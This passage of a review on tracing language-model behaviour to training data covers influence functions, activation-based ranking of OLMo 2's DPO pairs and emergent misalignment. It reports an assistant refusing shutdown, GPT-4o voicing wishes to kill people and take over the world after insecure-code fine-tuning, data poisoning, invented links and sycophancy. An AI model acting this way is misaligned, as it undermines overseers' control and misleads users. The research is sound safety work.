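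This is a narrower question than what the model would be like if it had never trained on z. An example might have mattered early on, when the network was forming its basic concepts, in ways that a small adjustment at the end cannot show. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such changes. They checked its accuracy against the local adjustment, not against retraining. EK-FAC did better than a plain dot product of gradients and about as well as a much slower standard method. So it estimates the effect of the local adjustment fairly well, but they did not test how well that effect matches the result of retraining without z, which is what investigators care about.

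In the method's defence, the leave-one-out score it fails to match is not very reliable either. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of retraining, and that it can miss effects that only a group of examples has together. Even a perfect leave-one-out score would therefore be a poor guide to some harmful behaviour.

### The 2023 results

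Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The largest models anyone had computed them for previously were image models with 300 million weights. They picked outputs such as factual completions, code and role-play, and searched pretraining data for the most influential 512-token passages.

In one output, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Anthropic,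 the AI company behind the work, called this shift towards more abstract connections in larger models perhaps the most striking trend in the results.

If that is right, a search for documents about AI systems refusing shutdown could miss much of what contributes to such an answer in a large model, and no harm filter would flag a passage about a man dying of thirst. However, the assistant that gave the answer was a larger, fine-tuned model, while the analysis covered smaller pretrained ones. The analysis therefore shows which passages could have made a model able to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

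Influence was also spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, adding one more copy of a passage with a score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 10%, were rare in the largest model, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight outputs they plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. Deleting the top-ranked passage would therefore change little, and the same is probably true of a bias spread over many examples.

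The search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so it probably missed some passages with more influence than the ones it found. The scores were also oddly sensitive to word order. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing that order brought its influence close to zero.

### Testing the methods on known causes

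Nobody knew which training passages had influenced those outputs, so a plausible list of passages was the best available evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test with known answers. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, and trained others on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammar pattern or stated a particular fact. If the full model got a test item right and the filtered model got it wrong, the removed sentences had presumably made the difference, and a good attribution method should rank them highest.

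The results varied a lot. For one pattern, in which "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For two others the best figure was 51%, and for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%. For facts, it was at most 35% for models trained on general text and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. These figures come from a favourable set-up in which the researchers also had a wrong version of each test sentence and subtracted its influence, and someone investigating a real harmful output may not have such a version.

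Some of the apparent errors are reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to use one. For facts, the method often found sentences that mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, which the researchers attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. Retraining did not isolate the facts well either, since removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% on general text and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

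A stereotype that links a group to a trait is probably more like a fact than a grammar rule, so the weaker results for facts seem more relevant here. Larger models have not obviously done better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. EK-FAC placed documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

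Keyword search sometimes beats all of these methods. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. It beats influence functions on some other benchmarks but not on others, partly because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once. *DATE-LM*, for instance, alters its fact-tracing documents to make attribution harder.

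In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one property of the data at a time to find out what goes wrong. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

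These methods may struggle to trace poisoned data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 planted documents all taught the same rule, and the methods performed worst with that sort of repetition.

Yu and colleagues blame two features of the standard calculation. It averages a document's score over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. It also uses a loss whose gradient almost disappears when the model is confident. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

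gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the usual loss keeps only 1% of the gradient. The better a model has learned a statement, the weaker the signal from the words that taught it.

Using log-odds gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one set-up, a plain comparison of gradients went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding them all. Switching to log-odds gradients also improved the results of retraining tests on a separate fact-tracing benchmark, by up to 4.9 times. This is the most encouraging recent result for gradient methods, but Yu and colleagues developed these changes on facts that depend on a few decisive words. A prejudice learned from thousands of ordinary sentences may have no such words.

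### When methods disagree

The choice of method matters a great deal to anyone who relies on these scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five data sets. The methods drew on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning), and shared words.

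In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same source of information. When the sources differed, accuracy exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings. Rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated over the full set of documents.

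Two investigators could therefore examine the same harmful answer and blame largely different documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. They also suggest that the methods may differ because each captures a different kind of influence, in which case combining them would give a fuller picture. That may help explain a behaviour, but a developer who wants to remove it needs to know which documents to remove, and even agreement between methods would not establish that.

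Zhe Li and colleagues reported weak results for influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The alternative associated with their work compares the model's internal state at the last token of each text, which takes far less computation than influence functions. It does not look like a general replacement, because Yu and colleagues found that it performed poorly in every setting of their benchmark.

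Part of the trouble may be the quantity investigators choose to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the loss on an output as f and found examples about the output's general subject rather than the trait under investigation. For example, if a model gives a sexist answer to a question about nursing, the loss depends on every word of the answer, so the top examples might simply be about nursing. Kowal and colleagues recovered the relevant examples more directly when they measured the trait through a concept inside the model.

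### Finding a related document

Keyword search does well on some benchmarks, but it does not replace gradients for tracing. It finds documents that resemble an output, while influence concerns what would change without them. A document may state a fact word for word and still be unnecessary because the model learned the fact from fifty others. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that influential examples do not always state the fact in question, although this mismatch shrinks with scale.

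OLMoTrace, the phrase lookup for OLMo 2, is the clearest case of text matching. Similarity search compares meaning instead of requiring identical words. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a search of this kind for the company's model Steerling-8B, covering 1.35 trillion tokens of training text in 11 billion pieces. Gradient methods are much less convenient at that scale. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with much smaller models and scored samples of about 5 million sentences.

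Guide Labs claims that the search traces harmful outputs to their sources "with striking clarity", but some of its published examples suggest otherwise. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", it displays a document about Abraham Lincoln. For the start of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, it displays a passage about disproving statements with counterexamples. These documents are related to the outputs and might have contributed to them, but the company reports no test of whether the model would have answered differently if it had not been trained on them. The company does report that harmful responses fell from 80% to 29% of test prompts, but it achieved this by changing concepts inside the model as it generated text, not by removing the documents the search found.

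Search can still narrow the field before an analysis that takes more compute. Grosse and colleagues sometimes selected candidate passages by shared words and computed gradients only for those. They warn that this favours passages with the same vocabulary as the output, which would exclude many of the more abstract influences they found in large models.

### Working backwards, and the price of checking

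Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question around. Instead of asking how a training passage affects an output, they ask how training on the output affects each passage. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the output more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. DABGO then scores each training passage by the difference between its loss in the two copies:

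score = |loss in copy 1 − loss in copy 2|.

This method assumes that influence is roughly symmetrical. It avoids computing a separate gradient for every training passage, but it requires two full passes over the training text, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

They tested it on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia summaries and one on books from Project Gutenberg. They trained the original model for a single step on the passages each method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the output changed, as a percentage. Gecko, in the table, is a similarity search based on embeddings.

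| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 was better at finding the single most relevant passage for a fact. For literary style, Gecko's top passage had more effect than DABGO's, but DABGO was clearly ahead with 20 passages. Berdoz and colleagues' explanation is that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages. The test somewhat favours DABGO, because training on a passage to see how an output changes is close to the reverse of what DABGO does. The measure also ignores direction, so a passage that makes the output less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

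Berdoz and colleagues' retraining test is more convincing. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages in the Gutenberg data that their method ranked highest for an output, then retrained the model from scratch. The model's loss on that output rose more than when they removed the passages that the other methods chose. But they tested only four outputs, on a model trained on 2 million tokens.

Other groups are also limited by computing. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs, for models no larger than GPT-2 medium, and had enough computing for only one random seed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, which would also require new training runs. Repeating a fine-tuning stage takes far less computing than repeating pretraining, so it is more practical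 for testing whether the examples a method identifies caused the harm.

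## Tracing a behaviour to training examples with internal activations

Xiao and Aranguri repeated a fine-tuning stage of OLMo 2 to check an attribution method that uses activations instead of gradients. The method measures the direction in which each training example pushes the model's internal state, and ranks the examples by how closely that direction matches the harmful behaviour. It requires access to the training data, as influence functions do, and to the model's weights from before and after the stage.

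### Preference pairs and what they teach

OLMo 2's developers first fine-tuned it on example answers and then used DPO (direct preference optimisation). Each DPO example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, an accepted response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the model as it was when DPO began, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻)) ] ),

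where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model gives the accepted response more probability than it did at the start, or the rejected response less. If the labels are the wrong way round, the same formula trains the model towards the worse response.

OLMo 2's developers labelled its 378,341 pairs automatically. They collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a random other response became the rejected one. When the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, the pair trained OLMo 2 to comply.

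### Turning behaviours and pairs into vectors

Take a prompt p that the model answered with r₀ before DPO and with r₁ afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri feed the prompt with each response to the earlier model and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the response, which gives ā. The behaviour vector is the difference:

b = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).

They treat each preference pair in the same way, again using the earlier model, and call the result a datapoint vector:

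d = ā(prompt, r⁺) − ā(prompt, r⁻).

The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|).

It is 1 when the pair pushes in exactly the direction of the behaviour, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when the pair pushes in the opposite direction. For example, suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for complying with harmful requests and one for following formatting instructions. Let b = (4, 3), which has length 5.

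| Pair | Datapoint vector | Dot product with b | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies with a harmful request and keeps to the format | (3, 4) | 24 | 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Accepted response to a harmless request follows the format far better | (0, 10) | 30 | 30/(5 × 10) = 0.60 |
| Accepted response refuses a harmful request | (−5, 0) | −20 | −20/(5 × 5) = −0.80 |

The harmless pair has the largest dot product because its vector is long, but the harmful pair has the highest cosine. Real activations have thousands of unlabelled dimensions, and the scores are lower. Most of the OLMo 2 pairs scored near zero, and the highest scored 0.59.

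A behaviour vector from one prompt also reflects that prompt's subject, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged many of them. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and attached triggers such as a word limit. The versions of OLMo 2 from before and after DPO each answered every request 100 times with the trigger and 100 times without it, and GPT-5-mini rated the answers for toxicity. The researchers kept only the 150 requests for which the post-DPO model gave toxic answers with the trigger and the toxicity score was zero in the other three conditions. They then averaged the behaviour vectors for these requests at layer 20 to get the probing vector.

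To check the probing vector, they added it to the activations of the earlier model, which normally refuses. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% when the request contained a trigger and barely changed when it did not. The vector therefore captured this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

### Removing the highest-ranked pairs

The test prompts were 120 harmful requests with triggers, taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. Each retrained model answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini judged which answers were harmful, agreeing with a human on 90.6% of 500 answers. After normal DPO, OLMo 2 7B gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, but the rate varied a lot between requests. When asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the model complied 95% of the time, but it always refused without the word limit.

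Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in three ways, using the probing vector, the gradient method LESS, and a judge that read both responses and scored how much more toxic the accepted one was. They removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the same starting point. In other runs they kept the pairs but switched their labels. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
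|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected using the probing vector reduced the behaviour by 63%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs had little effect. This is good evidence that the selected pairs helped cause the behaviour. However, they made up 8% of the training set, and removing them did not eliminate the behaviour. The retrained model still gave harmful answers 2.86% of the time, while the model before DPO almost never did.

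The case for the vector over the other rankings is weaker. With 3,000 pairs removed, LESS and the judge both did better than the vector. The judge's result at 3,000 pairs, or 0.8% of the data, was about as good as its result at 30,000, so a developer who wanted to delete as little as possible would choose the judge. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy further down the ranking, while similarity of activations remains meaningful. That may be true, but the study's margins of error cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs. Removing random pairs gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%, a spread twice the vector's lead over the judge at 30,000 pairs.

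The judge did well because many of these harmful examples look harmful. The pairs the vector ranked highest included a crude comic trading card about a real American football player and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In both, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. A model can tell that something is wrong with such pairs, consistent with the claim that models recognise harmful text. However, the judge's scores do not show that a word limit triggers the behaviour, and adding a score for how well each response followed instructions did not help.

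### Switching labels and dropping source models

Switching the labels of 30,000 pairs chosen with the probing vector gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, 1.66%, a reduction of 78%. Switching any 30,000 pairs might have produced some of this reduction, since switching random ones lowered the rate to 4.96%. Perhaps random switching weakens everything DPO teaches, including the harmful behaviour. With 12,000 switches the vector had little effect, and Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of pairs must be corrected to overcome the rest. That does not explain why LESS achieved 2.57% with the same number of switches.

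Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used. Removing pairs left this score and the score on a test of instruction-following essentially unchanged. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests, the refusal rate rose from 6.8% to 9.2% when the researchers used the vector to remove pairs, and to 11.2% when they used it to switch them. The rate rose almost as much when they chose pairs at random, so most of the increase was not specific to the vector.

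Next, they asked whether some of the 20 source models had supplied a disproportionate number of the harmful pairs. For each ranking, they found the four models with the highest proportion of accepted responses among the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair that contained a response from any of them. With the probing vector, this reduced the harmful rate to 2.33%. With a variant that ranks each pair by its highest cosine similarity to any of the 150 behaviour vectors, the rate fell to 1.17%. The mathematics score did not fall.

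This 85% reduction was the largest in the study, but it came from removing far more data. The four models the variant chose had written the accepted response in about 92,600 pairs, so removing them cut at least 24% of the training set. The four models the judge chose had written as little as 8.5% of accepted responses, and removing them gave 3.03%. Each ranking also gave a different set of four models, which makes it hard to say which models caused the behaviour.

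### What the ranking cost

Once the probing vector existed, ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost around $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. Xiao and Aranguri describe the vector as ten times cheaper "once trained", which leaves out the work of finding the 150 requests. That work required generating and scoring 8,000 × 100 × 2 × 2 = 3.2 million answers, about four times as many responses as the judge processed to rank the whole training set. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge did not.

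To search for those requests, the researchers also had to know in detail what they were looking for. They noticed the behaviour, built the vector, and then traced the behaviour. They tested only one behaviour in one family of models. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 shows the same behaviour more strongly, with 25% harmful answers, but all the retraining results come from the 7-billion-weight model.

### Searching without a target

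Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them first. They computed a vector for each of a random set of user prompts and preference pairs, then made a table of the cosine similarity between every prompt's vector and every pair's vector. A clustering program grouped similar rows and columns together. A block of high values means that a group of pairs pushes the model in the same direction as its answers to a group of prompts changed.

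People then had to read and interpret the blocks. One showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and a separate count confirmed that bold markers rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 per response. Another showed that it had learned to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards, together with pairs that rewarded compliance. Compliance increased even though the data also contained pairs in which the accepted response was a refusal, which had strongly negative scores with the same prompts.

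The same broad groups appeared in repeated random samples. On OLMo 3, the next model in the family, the method found a group of harmful role-play requests, for which harmful answers had risen from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. The method is useful for an auditor who does not know where to start. But the unusual format of some user prompts first drew attention to the behaviour triggered by word limits, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have found it. The block of harmful requests included prompts both with and without such a trigger.

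### Scoring examples before training

Their method extends work on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Researchers start from a description of the trait and obtain the direction by the usual subtraction, using responses with and without the trait.

To screen a fine-tuning set, they compare the response y in each example with the response y′ that the model would give to the same prompt x before training:

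projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector and a is the average activation. Suppose that one training response has a projection of 3 onto the "evil" direction and the model's own answer has 2.5. The difference is 0.5, so the example teaches little that the model does not already do. If another response has a projection of 2 and the model's own answer has −1, the difference is 3, and that example is more worrying despite its lower raw value.

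Computing this score doesn't require training on the data, so it could be used as a filter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors as a way to catch examples that content filters based on language models miss. This could help with data that looks harmless. However, the filter measures only traits that already have a vector.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected these scores to influence functions. Where an ordinary influence function starts from the gradient of the loss on one output, Concept Influence starts from the gradient of v · a(x), the strength of a concept at one layer while the model processes a test text:

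influence of z on the concept = ∇(v · a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Concept Influence reduces roughly to the projection difference if we ignore the curvature H and the way the weights link the test text to the training text. If we also leave out the model's own response y′, we get the vector filter, v · a(x, y). Both faster methods are therefore approximations of Concept Influence. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. The time for Concept Influence excludes the compute-intensive step of preparing the inverse Hessian.

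Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four data sets, each containing equal numbers of good and bad examples, and used a judge to score the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. They then ranked the examples, removed some and retrained the models.

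Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score in every setting. Training only on the highest-ranked examples raised it, and with insecure code the score went from about 1 on the full set to about 10. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. The fast methods did well when the bad data was similar to the behaviour under test, as with misaligned opinions, but much worse when it was very different. On a set of maths solutions containing deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

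A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. However, all the evil scores are low, and some of the reduction may come simply from using less data.

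### Why narrow training makes detection easier

Most of these experiments use models that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned on one kind of bad example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such models are unusually easy to read. They took 33 models that other training runs had given a narrow habit or a set of false facts, and compared each with its original version. They computed the difference in activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

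δ = mean(activations, fine-tuned model) − mean(activations, original model).

Even on unrelated text, δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, a tool that translates activations into words returned "Culinary". Adding δ to a fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made it produce text much like its training data. A language-model investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five questions. Investigators that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

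Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Cancelling δ inside the models made their predictions of the fine-tuning data worse. In two of the three models tested, it also improved predictions of ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant signal was a side effect of narrow data. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the signal, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigators mostly failed. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace.

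*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that changing how researchers generated the training data made models with the same implanted behaviour harder to interpret. It also reports that this changed how the training methods ranked by the interpretability of their models.

Minder and colleagues studied fine-tuned models, not rankings of training examples, so their finding does not directly refute Kowal and colleagues' results. But the same problem seems likely to arise in rankings. In a data set split evenly between good and bad medical advice, one direction separates the harmful examples from the rest. Examples in a real training set differ in thousands of ways, most of which have nothing to do with harm.

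The OLMo 2 experiment avoids this problem better than the others. Nobody implanted the behaviour, and the training pairs cover a wide range of subjects, with only a small share of them harmful. The probing vector still found pairs whose removal weakened the behaviour. This result is stronger evidence than success on a narrow data set, even though the 63% reduction may look less impressive.

### Asking what an example changes

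A ranking tells a developer which examples to inspect, but not what each one teaches. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to answer that second question for refusals. They took 75 features from a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and fitted a simple formula to predict how likely the model is to begin an answer with "I can't":

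predicted refusal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅,

where each x is the strength of a feature on the prompt and each w is a fitted coefficient. For each of 200 training examples, they made one small training step and calculated how the coefficients would change. An example can change them by altering the features or by altering the tendency to refuse, and the method separates the two effects.

One training example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as one would hope. It also made the model more likely to refuse when a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups was active, and less likely to refuse when a feature for copyright permission was active. Side effects like these would be hard to guess from the example's text.

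The simple formula approximates the model poorly, however. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 69.6% of prompts in a mix of harmful and harmless ones, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it scored 63.9%, against 50% for guessing. An explanation of how a training example changes the formula may therefore miss much of the example's effect on the model.

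People reviewed the examples the method had flagged and removed those that seemed to teach the wrong thing. A model retrained on the remaining examples correctly decided whether to refuse on 84.0% of 200 test prompts, compared with 79.5% after training on all the examples, a difference of nine prompts. Automatic removal improved the result by only one prompt, and the model had scored 85.0% before any of this fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because they used a single random seed and did not test whether removing random examples would work as well.

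### Predicting what a preference set will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a preference dataset before DPO. The dataset was Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo models, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, did most of the work and is building the method into a product.

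The researchers run both responses in every pair through the model and record which features are active. They group features that tend to appear together, and group pairs whose responses cover similar topics. Within each group of pairs, they calculate how much more often a set of features appears in accepted responses than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the data:

Δ = (accepted − rejected, inside the group) − (accepted − rejected, outside it).

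Suppose that in pairs about crime fiction, features for refusal appear in 20% of accepted responses and 50% of rejected ones, while in other pairs the figures are 30% and 25%. Then Δ = −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35, which suggests that DPO will make the model refuse less when a request resembles crime fiction. Subtracting the difference found in other pairs removes patterns that hold throughout the data, such as a preference for longer answers.

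They then ran DPO and compared the predicted changes in features with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9) in features of the responses across the data set, but only 58% in how the model responded to particular kinds of prompt. Those responses are harder to predict because many of these groups of prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so the 0.9 does not show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

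Some of the predictions were useful. The analysis found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often ones with a fictional setting, and DPO did make the model less safe. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also reports that the model learned to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and that almost all of the links were invented. The model learned to praise nonsensical physics theories too, but its overall sycophancy barely changed, so a general test would have missed this. Nobody would have written a test for the pattern in one small group of fan fiction, where characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the accepted responses describe this in detail.

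Finding a lesson in the data is only part of the job, and Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to stop a model from learning it. Developers can remove the data, add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model attributes it to the prompt, or steer the activations while the model trains. They can also change the reward directly:

new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted concept),

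where λ sets the size of the penalty. To test these methods, the researchers planted a habit of mentioning goblins by altering the responses to 5% of the prompts. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions, and all four methods reduced the habit substantially. But they had built the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so the experiment tested the removal of a known habit. With the behaviours they had discovered in Dolci, the results were mixed. Goodfire says that removing the responsible data restored refusals to harmful requests with a fictional setting, but that its methods only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

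## Harm that no single training example shows

Attribution methods work best when some training examples are clearly worse than the rest. But a model can also learn something harmful from many individually harmless examples, or from examples whose visible flaw is much narrower than the harm it causes.

### Bias as a proportion

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences about doctors, 900 with "he" and 100 with "she". The sentence "The doctor said he would call back" contains nothing biased for a content filter to flag. A model trained on all 1,000 may still learn to associate doctors with men, and deleting any one sentence would make almost no difference.

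| Change to the data | "He" | "She" | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Delete one "he" sentence | 899 | 100 | 89.99% |
| Delete 500 "he" sentences | 400 | 100 | 80.0% |
| Delete 800 "he" sentences | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |
| Add 800 "she" sentences | 900 | 900 | 50.0% |

A developer who used deletion to reach parity would have to remove 80% of the text about doctors, even though nothing is wrong with any of it.

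An influence function cannot help choose the 800 sentences. Take the simplest possible model, with one weight θ equal to the log-odds of "he", log[p/(1 − p)]. After training, p = 0.9. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) = −0.1 for a "he" sentence and p = 0.9 for a "she" sentence, and the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.09. The formula −H⁻¹∇L then gives

- every "he" sentence: 0.1/0.09 ≈ 1.1
- every "she" sentence: −0.9/0.09 = −10

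All 900 "he" sentences tie for the highest score. Each "she" sentence has nine times as much influence in the opposite direction, so counting each of them nine times in the training loss would produce parity without deleting anything. Real sentences differ in more than their pronouns and would not tie exactly, but small differences in score would be a poor reason to delete one and keep another. Someone also has to choose the target, which could be, for example, half and half or the actual share of men among doctors. Nothing in the training text determines which is right.

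The example suggests that attribution could still help if investigators traced a bias to a group of examples and changed that group's weight. *IFFair* (2025) describes such a method for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people. The method adds up each training example's influence on all members of a privileged group, does the same for an unprivileged group, and reweights the examples to reduce unfairness. However, it needs a record of each person's group, which ordinary web text lacks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting and filtering.

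A better test for language models comes from research on emergent misalignment.

### Visible flaws with invisible breadth

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on insecure code. In a typical example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer also gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. A programmer can spot the flaw. But when asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned GPT-4o expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, neither of which the code mentions.

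*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts earlier control experiments in which models did not become misaligned after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. These results make it hard to say that the harm is in the code, since a reader who saw only the answers could not tell the educational set from the harmful one.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of about 20% for GPT-4o came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. For the newer GPT-4.1, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50%.

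Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 sentence openings, and used a judge to score the completions from 0 to 10. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure copy wrote about threatening the other person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but the only open models to show it in both training runs were DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion).

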